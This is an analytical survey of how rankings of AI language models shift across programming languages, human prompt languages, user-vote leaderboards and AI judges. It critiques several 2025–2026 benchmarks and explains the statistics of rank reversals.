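Spearman's rho, averaged over the 15 pairs of languages, is 0.912, but it can be high even when the middle of the table changes order. Kimi, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 rank in opposite orders in C++ and Python, yet rho between those two languages is still 0.86 because the other four models keep the same ranks. The three are also nearly tied. In Python they score 0.435 (GPT-5.4), 0.427 (Kimi) and 0.418 (GLM-5), while Gemini leads Claude by at least 0.11 in every language. Zhong and colleagues tried 512 other ways of weighting the parts of the score. The top two never changed, and only Kimi and GPT-5.4 swapped places.

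The stability disappeared on a second set of data, 744 real changes in which a developer added a logging statement to an existing function and changed nothing else in it. The average rho fell to 0.195, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.400. Gemini came first in Python, Go and C# but last in C++, where GLM-5 came first. Small samples may explain much of this. Python has 426 of the cases, C# has 34 and C++ only 23, spread over six projects that count equally. Zhong and colleagues ran every model five times, but repeated runs do not make up for having so few cases. The larger set is better evidence on how far rankings carry over, although restoring a statement to finished code is easier than deciding what to log.

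### The same contest problems in twelve languages

Whole programs are a harder test of whether a Python ranking carries over. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) converted the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, which tests only Python, so that a program in any of twelve languages reads its input as plain text and prints its answer. Every language therefore has the same problems and hidden tests. They ran 24 configurations of open-weight models ten times each on problems from February to May 2025.

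The published pass rates give these values of Spearman's rho between the Python ranking and five others:

| Language | Rho with the Python ranking |
|---|---|
| C++ | 0.91 |
| Java | 0.89 |
| JavaScript | 0.70 |
| Go | 0.64 |
| Rust | 0.62 |

A Python ranking is thus a good guide to C++ and Java and a much weaker one to Go and Rust. A few models cause most of the disagreement, as their pass rates show:

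| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025, reasoning) | 74.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (medium effort) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 56.0 | 37.3 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.8 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
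| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 36.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 | 34.3 |

Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B ranks fourth of the 24 models in Python and 22nd in Rust. Its sister model falls from a tie for ninth in Python to last in Rust. These two models account for about three fifths of the squared rank changes between the two languages. Excluding them and two Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 raises rho between Python and Rust from 0.62 to 0.88.

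The strongest models also rank differently across languages. Qwen3-235B leads gpt-oss-120b by 3 points in Python, which is within the usual variation between runs, but trails it by 23 points in Rust.

Ivanova and colleagues also report that models do best in Python, averaging about 48%, compared with about 44% in C++ and Java, and conclude that current models have learned more from Python. The two Nemotron models and the two trained on R1's output account for about four fifths of the average gap between Python and C++. The three models with the best averages over all twelve languages score one or two points higher in C++ than in Python.

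### The language of the training solutions

*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, based on training data, for why a model that solves 64% of the problems in Python would solve 3% in Rust. The paper tests 37 models in Python and C++ on 232 problems from China's national informatics olympiad and from the ICPC, a contest for university teams. These problems are much harder than LiveCodeBench's. The table gives Pass@1 for eight of the models.

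| Model | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 44.3 |
| o4-mini | 33.3 | 46.1 |
| o3-mini | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.2 | 5.9 |

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen and Llama models by training them on R1's outputs. All six of these that OJBench includes do worse in C++ than in Python. The OlympicCoder models were trained on R1's C++ solutions to contest problems, and they score nearly the same in both languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to this difference in training data.

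The comparison is informative because the students share a teacher, R1, which is equally good in Python and C++. They therefore cannot have inherited a weakness in C++ from it. Of the two 32-billion-parameter students, the distilled Qwen model leads by 2 points in Python, while OlympicCoder leads by 6 in C++. The comparison is still not a controlled experiment, since the two sets of training examples surely differed in more than the programming language. The results of Ivanova and colleagues fit the same explanation. The Nemotron models, which they describe as having had no explicit training in several programming languages, fall the most.

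Wang and colleagues also write that most reasoning models do better in C++, and suggest that its speed helps programs finish within the contests' strict time limits. But in their table, only nine of the 20 reasoning models have a higher Pass@1 in C++. Five are closed models from OpenAI and Google, which gain between 4 and 13 points, and the other four are open-weight models, which gain less than 1 point each. If speed were the whole reason, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B should have gained too. OpenAI and Google may have trained on more C++, but they do not publish what they train on.

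### Programs that fail for other reasons

A model can score low in one language because of how the benchmark checks programs. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiOOP, which has the same 267 tasks in six programming languages. Each task requires a program organized into classes, which are templates that bundle data with the functions that use it. Under the benchmark's main measure, a program must pass its tests and use the class and function names specified in the task.

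On that measure GPT-4o mini, the best of 14 mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, falls from 48% in Python to 13% in C#. On the tests alone it falls from 59% to 22%, which is about as steep. In other languages the two measures tell different stories:

| Language | GPT-4o mini, tests only | GPT-4o mini, tests and names |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 58.9 | 48.1 |
| PHP | 57.6 | 4.4 |
| JavaScript | 52.4 | 30.4 |
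| C++ | 23.1 | 15.3 |
| C# | 21.7 | 12.6 |
| Java | 17.0 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o mini solves nearly as many tasks in PHP as in Python, but almost all of its PHP programs fail the check on names. Either it does not use the requested names in PHP, or the checker, which the researchers translated from Python, does not detect how PHP programs express them. GPT-4o mini ranks first in all six languages by tests alone, but StarCoder2, Phi-3-medium and Qwen2.5-14B all rank above it in Java when names count too.

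Counting only the tests still leaves some reversals. Qwen2.5-14B is second in five languages but eighth in C#, where it solves 0.5% of the tasks, or about one. At such low pass rates, the order among the weaker models is mostly due to luck.

On the contest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passes 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is JavaScript with added type labels. The model ranks 20th in Python and last in JavaScript. The 14-billion-parameter version passes 22.6% in JavaScript. The larger model is almost certainly at least as good at JavaScript, so its low score probably comes from something like the way a JavaScript program must read its input. Ivanova and colleagues warn that such formatting failures can lower scores.

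### Tasks from real projects

Unlike contest problems, bugs in real projects cannot be identical in every language. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) gave agents bug reports from Multi-SWE-bench, a collection of repository-level tasks in eight languages, and asked them to write a test that reproduces each bug. The test must fail on the faulty code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. The study covered 12 combinations of agent and model on 340 tasks, with 40 or 45 per language.

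The success rate on Python was above the all-language figure in all 12 combinations, and the rates on Go and C++ were below it in all 12. Differences between the tasks, and not only in how well models handle each language, may partly explain this. The developers' own tests changed 24 lines on average for the Python bugs and 294 for the C++ bugs. The C++ projects were also the largest, at nearly a million lines each.

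A model can fail a task because of its testing habits, even if it understands the bug and knows the programming language perfectly. In a C++ project called Catch2, an agent wrote four tests that all behaved correctly, but they changed the output of an older test that runs many others together and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The older test failed, so the agent got no credit.

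Such differences make it unsafe to compare one model's Python score with its C++ score. They matter much less when comparing ranks, because every model is tested on the same awkward C++ projects. The table gives success rates for four models that all used the agent MOpenHands.

| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.5 | 37.5 | 46.7 | 71.1 | 42.5 |
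| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.5 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.5 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0 | 42.5 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 37.5 |

Every model scores far lower in C++ than in Python, but their order changes little. Claude Sonnet 5 is first or tied for first in seven of the eight languages and last in Java. Even that reversal is uncertain, because there are only 40 Java tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 trails GPT-5.6 Luna by 12.5 points, or five tasks.

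Changing the agent affects the ranking more than changing the language does. With MOpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats the larger V4-Pro in all eight languages. With MSWE-agent, which gives the model a more restricted set of commands, V4-Pro wins in five languages, Flash wins in Go, and they tie in C and C++. Flash's overall success rate is 55% with one agent and 12% with the other. A leaderboard that lets each developer choose an agent therefore ranks combinations of model and agent, and a model's rank in Rust may reflect how well its agent handles Rust projects.

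### Coding problems in English, Japanese and Chinese

Coding prompts are also written in a human language, so a coding test can vary both the human language and the programming language. In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. They used 756 problems from AtCoder, a contest site that publishes in Japanese and English, 100 from LeetCode, which publishes in English and Chinese, and 288 from BigCodeBench, which is in English. Native speakers corrected machine translations into the missing languages. Each model attempted every problem in Python five times, and the researchers report the median.

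Models generally did best in the languages each site publishes in. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 86.5% of LeetCode's medium problems in Chinese, 82.7% in English and 68.6% in Japanese. Memorization may explain part of this pattern. Tokumasu and colleagues point out that the original problem statements were online for models to train on, while the new translations were not.

Among the smaller open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B beats Llama-3.1-8B, which beats Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, in every prompt language, apart from ties at zero on the hardest problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B comes from a Chinese company but does best in English at all four AtCoder levels. On the second-easiest level it solves 76.2% in English, 69.3% in Chinese and 49.7% in Japanese. The order of the stronger models is less stable, as results on the hardest AtCoder problems show. The researchers also ran these problems in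 C++.

| Model | Python: English | Python: Japanese | Python: Chinese | C++: English | C++: Japanese | C++: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 70.9 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| o3-mini | 50.3 | 63.5 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 40.2 |

In Python, DeepSeek leads with English and Chinese prompts and o3-mini leads with Japanese ones. With Japanese prompts, o3-mini scores 13 points higher than with English ones in Python but only half a point higher in C++, though the Japanese text is the same. GPT-4o has a Japanese advantage only in C++. A difference in reading skill should appear whatever programming language the model writes, so something else must cause most of these gaps. The C++ results partly match those on OJBench. On these problems, o3-mini scores at least 9 points higher in C++ than in Python with every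 prompt language. DeepSeek-V3.2 gains at least 14 points, whereas its older relative DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing on OJBench.

GPT-4o's scores on BigCodeBench differed widely by prompt language in the study, probably for reasons that have little to do with understanding. It solved 57.3% of the tasks in Japanese, 28.8% in English and 20.1% in Chinese, making it the best model in Japanese but worse than Llama-3.1-8B in English. Its typical program was 38 lines long with Japanese prompts, 16 with English and 12 with Chinese. It may have left out code that the tests required, and a different instruction about answer format might remove the gap.

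Tokumasu and colleagues then tried machine translation as a remedy, this time without correcting the translations. Translating the AtCoder problems into English helped the small open-weight models, with a median gain of 3.2 points, but hurt GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a median loss of 5.3. DeepSeek lost the most. On the hardest problems, it solved 52.9% with AtCoder's own English statements but only 24.3% to 31.7% with machine translations from Japanese or Chinese. With the same translations, o3-mini solved 46.0% to 53.6%, close to its usual 50.3%. Which of these two models ranks higher in English therefore depends on whether the problem statements are AtCoder's own or machine-translated.

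The same difficulty affects the study's extension to Thai, Slovak, Finnish, Bulgarian and Norwegian, each of which has less than 1% as much text on the web as English. The researchers translated the AtCoder problems into these languages with the machine translation service DeepL and kept the models and tests the same. A model's low score on the Thai version may therefore be due to its weakness in Thai or to a bad translation.

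## User votes and AI judges in different languages

Evaluators can test a program by running it, but they have no similar test for an essay or a letter of complaint, so they ask people or another language model which of two answers is better. A ranking built from these preferences can change with language because a model writes badly in one language, voters in different languages like different answers, an AI judge grades differently depending on the language, or few people voted.

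### From votes to ratings

The best-known source of such votes is Arena (formerly LMArena), whose ratings agreed closely with round-trip translation. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into one rating per model. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

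P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1450 and B has a rating of 1350, the exponent is (1350 − 1450)/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, so A's probability of winning is 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a gap of 400 points gives the higher-rated model a 91% chance.

In practice, a program starts from the votes and searches for the ratings that make them most probable. If A won 64 of 100 votes against B, and B won 64 of 100 against C, the best-fitting ratings put A 200 points above C and predict that A would win 76% of votes between them, even if no one voted on A against C. The method can rank many models from a limited number of votes, but only by assuming that each model has a single strength that explains all its results.

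Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model's rating changes no prediction. An evaluator can therefore compare a model's rank on a Chinese list with its rank on an English list, but cannot compare its ratings. The same is true of information capacity.

A model's overall rank can differ a good deal from its rank in one language. In May 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS was seventh on Arena's overall list and first on its Chinese list. Overall ranks also go out of date quickly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) placed the same model 13th of 52, using votes from April to July 2025. Five of the 12 models above it came out after the beginning of May.

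### When voters disagree

An overall list can put a model first that no group of voters puts first. Suppose that half the voters write in English and half in Chinese, and that they vote on three invented models as follows:

| Result | English voters | Chinese voters | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B beats C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A beats C | 86% | 14% | 50% |

English voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and Chinese voters rank them C, B, A. The pooled votes put B first, 70 points ahead of A and C, which tie. The pooled ratings predict that B beats A 60% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time among English voters and 80% among Chinese voters.

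The pooled ratings also reproduce the pooled percentages exactly, so no one could tell from the combined data that there are two groups. B is a sensible compromise for someone who must choose one model without knowing who will use it. If English voters cast more than three quarters of the votes, A comes first and the overall ranking matches the English one.

### Many rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues argue that real Arena votes contain this kind of disagreement, and that language is its main source. They used 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, in 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking, then a separate one for every language, language family, task type and combination of these with at least 50 votes, for 389 rankings in all.

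In one analysis of user votes, 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. The global ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes. The global top five (Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of its earlier previews, Grok 4 and o3) moved between 5 and 14 places on average in the rankings for individual language families. Grok 4 came last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

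One proposed remedy is a portfolio, a small set of rankings that together "cover" most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. The simplest method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking alone covered 21%.

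### How much of the disagreement is noise

Cancelled votes are weak evidence of disagreement between groups. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 of the 100 cancel. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this split for two models 100 points apart, even if every voter has the same tastes, because one model can write the better answer to one prompt and the worse answer to the next. The global ranking's lack of confidence can also be explained without disagreement between groups. Arena often matches models of similar strength, as Moondra and colleagues note, and the right forecast for two nearly equal models is close to 50%.

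They also write that the top 50 models on Arena's website were within 50 points of each other on 4 May, so the first would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time. On the Elo scale, a 50-point gap means a 57% win rate. Their conversion table uses e where the Elo formula has 10, so it gives 73% for a 400-point gap instead of 91%. A 57% win rate is still modest, but a thousand votes are enough to distinguish it from 50%. The first and fiftieth models in their own global ranking are also much further apart, at 268 points. That gap means a win rate of 82% on the Elo scale, or 66% if their ratings follow the conversion table.

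The more serious problem is that the groups are small. Each vote compares two models, so fifty votes give each of the 52 models about two appearances on average. A model that wins both of its votes gets an extremely high rating, and one that loses both gets an extremely low one, because there are no other results to moderate the rating. Ratings fitted to few votes therefore spread far apart whether or not the voters agree, yet Moondra and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign of agreement within a group.

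A ranking based on user votes in one language and category can rest on little evidence. Among Italian votes on creative writing, an experimental Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental Amazon Nova model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted ratings still ranked all four, with Llama first and GPT-4.1 mini last.

As a control, Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to randomly formed groups of votes, and the ratings spread much less than in the language groups. This would show that the wider spread was not just due to small groups if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but they do not state the sizes, and larger random groups would have a narrower spread anyway. They also scored each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. This favors small groups, since a ranking with 52 adjustable ratings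 can match 50 votes very closely even if it predicts new votes poorly.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) provides direct evidence of the effect of small samples. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges decide Arena comparisons, fitted separate ratings for 13 languages, and compared these with ratings from human votes in all languages together. The table shows averages over the eight judges for six of the 13 languages.

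| Language | Prompts | Average error (Elo points) | Spearman's rho with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,423 | 87 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 2,308 | 146 | 0.85 |
| Vietnamese | 793 | 274 | 0.77 |
| German | 773 | 145 | 0.84 |
| Italian | 175 | 334 | 0.51 |
| Persian | 158 | 355 | 0.68 |

Kargi and Salinas attribute the largest errors to sparse data, which allow extreme Bradley-Terry ratings. Sample size can't be the only cause, since Vietnamese and German have almost the same number of prompts but very different errors. Some of the error may be real disagreement, because the comparison is with voters in all languages. But a separate ranking fitted to a few hundred prompts is still likely to vary widely from sampling alone.

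The same problem could explain much of the movement in the global top five. Models at the top have almost no room to rise, so noise pushes them down. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025 and the votes end on 25 July, so its last place in a small language family probably rests on very few comparisons. If the family rankings were unrelated to the global one, the first-placed model would fall about 25 places on average. Movements of 5 to 14 places therefore mean that the rankings agree substantially, but they do not show how much of the remaining difference comes from voters' tastes.

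The 96% coverage is even weaker evidence, because coverage does not penalize a ranking for wrong predictions, and the choice among the five rankings is made after the vote is known. A ranking that predicts every pair with high confidence and its exact reverse would together cover every vote. Even random rankings would score well. A ranking with extreme ratings makes high-confidence predictions for almost every pair of models, and if its order were random, about half of those predictions would be right. Five such rankings would cover 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, of the votes without containing any information about voters.

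The rankings chosen for the portfolio also seem to result from small samples. At the 65% threshold, the step-by-step search picks rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge, but none from English prompts, which supply more than half of the votes. When Moondra and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, seven rankings still covered 95% of votes, although no real group of voters is that predictable when choosing between two good answers.

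They also looked for small portfolios of models that would satisfy most voters. Six models chosen by one method covered 39% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six of the global ranking, and another method reached 61%. These estimates rely on the same 389 rankings, so they have the same problem. Some gain is still plausible, because the global top six includes three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a voter who dislikes one version gains little from the others.

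Voters in different languages may well prefer different models, but this study does not establish how much. A stronger test would set aside some votes in each language and check whether a ranking fitted to that language's remaining votes predicts them better than both the global ranking and a ranking fitted to an equally large random sample of votes.

### Maximal and robust lotteries

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, did test on votes they had set aside. They look for a set of good models rather than a ranking. The result is a lottery, a list of models with a probability for each. A provider could use it to draw a model at random for each user.

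They explain the method with three invented models. These are the win rates implied by their numbers:

| Result | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 beats model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 beats model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 beats model 3 | 80% | 20% |

In English, model 1 beats both of the others. In Spanish, each model beats one of the other two and loses to the third, so no ranking can describe the preferences and a Bradley-Terry fit would give all three models equal ratings.

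A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability so that no single model beats a random draw from the lottery more than half the time. In English it gives model 1 a probability of 100%, and in Spanish it gives each of the three models one third. When the votes are pooled, the result depends heavily on the share of voters using each language. If 51% of the voters write in English, model 1 beats both of the others overall and gets all the probability. If 49% do, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 about 1%.

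A robust lottery avoids this by maximizing its lowest win rate across all combinations of language and opponent.

| Choice | Probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3 | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 100%, 0%, 0% | 20% |
| Even split | 33%, 33%, 33% | 30% |
| Robust lottery | 67%, 33%, 0% | 40% |

Model 1 alone does worst against model 3 in Spanish. Adding model 2 helps because model 2 beats model 3 in Spanish, although it loses to model 1 in both languages. A model's inclusion in a robust lottery therefore doesn't prove that it is the best choice for anyone. A provider that knows each user's language can do better by using the maximal lottery for that language, which guarantees 50% in both languages.

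Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to 37,109 votes on 23 models, with prompts in English (26,172 votes), Polish (4,842), Russian (3,530) and Chinese (2,565). Moondra and colleagues used votes from the same public release, so the two studies are not independent. With all votes pooled, the probability in the maximal lottery was all on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the robust lottery, it was spread across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

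On the held-out fifth of the votes, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served language and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. This is better evidence of real differences between languages than coverage is, but part of the gain comes from spreading the probability over several strong models. That protects against noise in any grouping of votes, so randomly formed groups might show some of the same gain. The pooled lottery's win rate was about 6 points lower on new votes than on the votes used to choose it, while the robust lottery's was only about 2 points lower.

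Khalaf and colleagues also list pairs of models on which voters in different languages disagree most. These pairs have "reversal rates" of 42% to 47%, where the reversal rate is the chance that two randomly drawn votes on a pair come from languages with opposite majorities. In the leading example, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, English voters preferred Opus in 54 comparisons, while Chinese, Polish and Russian voters preferred Gemini in 5, 17 and 10.

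The 47% rate depends only on those counts (2 × 54/86 × 32/86), so it would be the same whether the majorities were overwhelming or a single vote. With five Chinese comparisons, the majority is close to random. If the two models in every pair were equally good in every language, the majorities in all three smaller languages would differ from the English majority in one pair out of eight, or about 30 of the 253 pairs. A handful of such pairs is weak evidence about Chinese or Polish voters.

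### AI judges that grade differently in each language

Human votes are slow to collect and scarce in most languages, so many evaluators use a language model as the judge. The choice of judge can change a ranking even within one language, and changing the language adds another source of variation. Kargi and Salinas cite the Arena-Hard benchmark, on which Gemini 2.5 falls from second place to eighth when the judge changes.

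Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six judge models grade the same programs in eight languages, on a scale from 0 to 100. Coding agents had written the programs for 55 tasks. GPT-4o gave the highest average scores in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges reversed their order between languages by more than chance would explain. In the largest reversal, GPT-4o scored the programs 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

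Since the programs were identical, the differences must come from the judges. The judges are ranked by how high their marks are, and this part of the study doesn't test whether those marks are right. A generous judge doesn't necessarily change a ranking of models. If GPT-4o adds 10 points to every model's work in English, the order stays the same. The order changes only if the judge is more generous to some models than others, or if an evaluator uses different judges for different models. A fixed pass mark is also unreliable across languages, because the same program could pass in English and fail in Spanish.

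Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human labels. They estimate the interaction between judge and language by subtracting averages, just as one does for the interaction between model and language, and remove it from the scores. On tasks not used for the estimate, the average Kendall's tau between languages rose from 0.65 to 0.90. The rise is nearly guaranteed, because the method removes the part of the scores that makes the judges' order differ between languages. They point out that the correction could also remove real differences in how well a judge understands each language.

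They therefore checked the method against human preferences. Five judges scored pairs of answers from M-RewardBench, a public collection in which people had marked the better answer. The judges' combined verdict agreed with the human choice in 68.7% of 700 cases before the correction and 76.6% after it.

The correction itself can't easily explain the gain. In each language the corrections sum to zero across the five judges, so averaging all five cancels them and should leave the combined verdict unchanged. Another step must have produced the improvement, possibly the handling of ties. The researchers counted ties as disagreement with the human choice, so anything that breaks ties would raise the agreement rate.

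### Judging text in related languages

Grading identical programs shows how judges differ, but most evaluations grade text that the tested models write in each language. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. They drew the settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, from the same distribution in each language. GPT-5 mini then graded 100 conversations for each model in each language.

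Average grammar scores ranked the six models in the same order in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal report that the rankings for coherence, meaning whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, did not match, with a Kendall's tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges cannot assess coherence reliably across languages without adjustment for each one.

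Their published averages do not fit this result. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 take the top two places in every language, followed by Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral, with Command-R and Llama-3.1-8B last. Tau calculated from these averages is at least 0.83 for every pair of languages. The reported values may come from a different calculation, but the averages show no breakdown in agreement between languages.

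The order did change on another measure. The judge tried to work out the original settings from each finished conversation, which tests whether the writer had followed them. GPT-4.1 mini came first in Estonian, with 62% of the settings recovered, but scored 34% in Finnish, well behind Llama-3.3-70B's 62%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75% in Hungarian and 36% in Finnish. Tau between languages, again calculated from the averages, is only 0.14 to 0.20.

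This instability may reflect real differences between the conversations rather than errors by the judge. Chung and Freienthal kept the settings constant but not the conversations, and GPT-4.1 mini may have followed its instructions less well in Finnish. They acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out differences in quality. Human ratings could settle the question, but the study has them for only 100 Estonian conversations, and the three raters agreed only moderately.

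Comparisons with human votes suggest that AI judges do worse outside their strongest languages. Kargi and Salinas used eight judges to rank models on a mostly English set of Arena votes, and the judges' rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. On compar:IA, a French government site where people vote on answers in French, rho was 0.72 to 0.85 for the seven judges tested, and each did worse than on the Arena set. Language may not be the only reason, since compar:IA has different voters and 116 models instead of 55, which leaves fewer comparisons for each model.

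The judges also failed in different ways. Kargi and Salinas normally count a judge's narrow preference as less than a full win, based on the difference between the scores it gives the two answers. On Arena, this cut the average rating error by 74% to 85% in each of the 13 languages, including from 146 to 28 points in Chinese. In French, it slightly improved the rankings from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss judges, but it reduced rho from 0.85 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.81 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B. For these two judges, the score difference barely predicted which answer people preferred. When shown the same two French answers in the opposite order, Qwen3-32B changed its winner 47% of the time.

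## What a reversal shows about a model's abilities

In *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. The games included guessing a hidden word, negotiating over a set of items and finding a way through a map, and a program scored every round by fixed rules. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3.6-35B beat Gemma-4-26B 61.7 to 49.0 in Chinese but lost 42.5 to 57.9 in German. This reversal might mean that the two models have uneven abilities, with Qwen strong in Chinese and Gemma in German.

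A reversal between Chinese and German shows that at least one of the two models is uneven across languages only if three conditions hold. Both leads must be too large to come from luck. The scores must reflect skill, not test questions that one model saw in training. The Chinese and German tests must differ in language and in nothing else that favors either model, a condition that already fails for information capacity because tokenizers differ. Even if all three hold, the reversal does not show which model is uneven or why.

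### How often luck reverses a small lead

A benchmark contains a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on this sample and its score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% on 1,000 questions, this is 1.5 points. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

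√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n)

Suppose model A would answer 60% of all English questions of a given type correctly and model B 59%. On a 1,000-question test, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, more than twice A's true lead, so B scores higher about 32% of the time. If A has the same 1-point lead in Chinese and an evaluator asks 1,000 questions in each language, the two tests will rank the models differently about 44% of the time, even though A is better in both.

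Two models usually answer the same questions, though, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Questions that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If only A is right on a share a of the questions and only B on a share b, the standard error of the paired difference is

√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

The table applies this to the same 1-point lead.

| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Standard error (points) | Chance that B comes out ahead |
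|---|---|---|
| 48% (independent errors) | 2.2 | 32% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 16% |

The paired formula requires every model's answer to every question. Readers who have only the published averages have to use the unpaired formula, which usually overstates the uncertainty.

### Significant leads in both languages

A lead is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points when the standard error is 2.2 points. To establish a reversal, A's lead in English and B's lead in Chinese must both be significant.

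A significant change in the gap between two models is easy to mistake for a reversal. If A leads B by 6 points in English and trails by 1 in Chinese, the 7-point change is significant, but it shows only that A's advantage shrinks in Chinese. A may still be slightly better in both languages.

Hakimov and colleagues ran each language once and give no margins of error, but the number of rounds allows a rough estimate. Each model played 400 rounds per language (380 in Chinese), so the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about 4 points. Qwen's lead of 12.7 points in Chinese and Gemma's lead of 15.4 in German are both well above twice that. Qwen's lead in English is only 5 points, so the data establish a reversal between Chinese and German but not between English and German.

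Searching for reversals across many models and languages requires a stricter significance threshold, because some reversals will look significant by luck. Nine models and 30 languages, for example, give 36 pairs of models and 435 pairs of languages, or 15,660 combinations to check. Testing one pair of models in two languages does not require a stricter threshold, because both leads have to be significant. In INCLUDE-2.0, another model outscored the overall leader on 36 sets of questions, but only eight of those differences were significant.

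The formulas above apply to accuracies. For other statistics, such as a rank correlation, evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the statistic and repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *SPENCE* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, uses 100 repetitions to get an interval for Kendall's tau. To test for a reversal, an evaluator would bootstrap A's lead in each language and check that the whole interval is above zero in one and below zero in the other.

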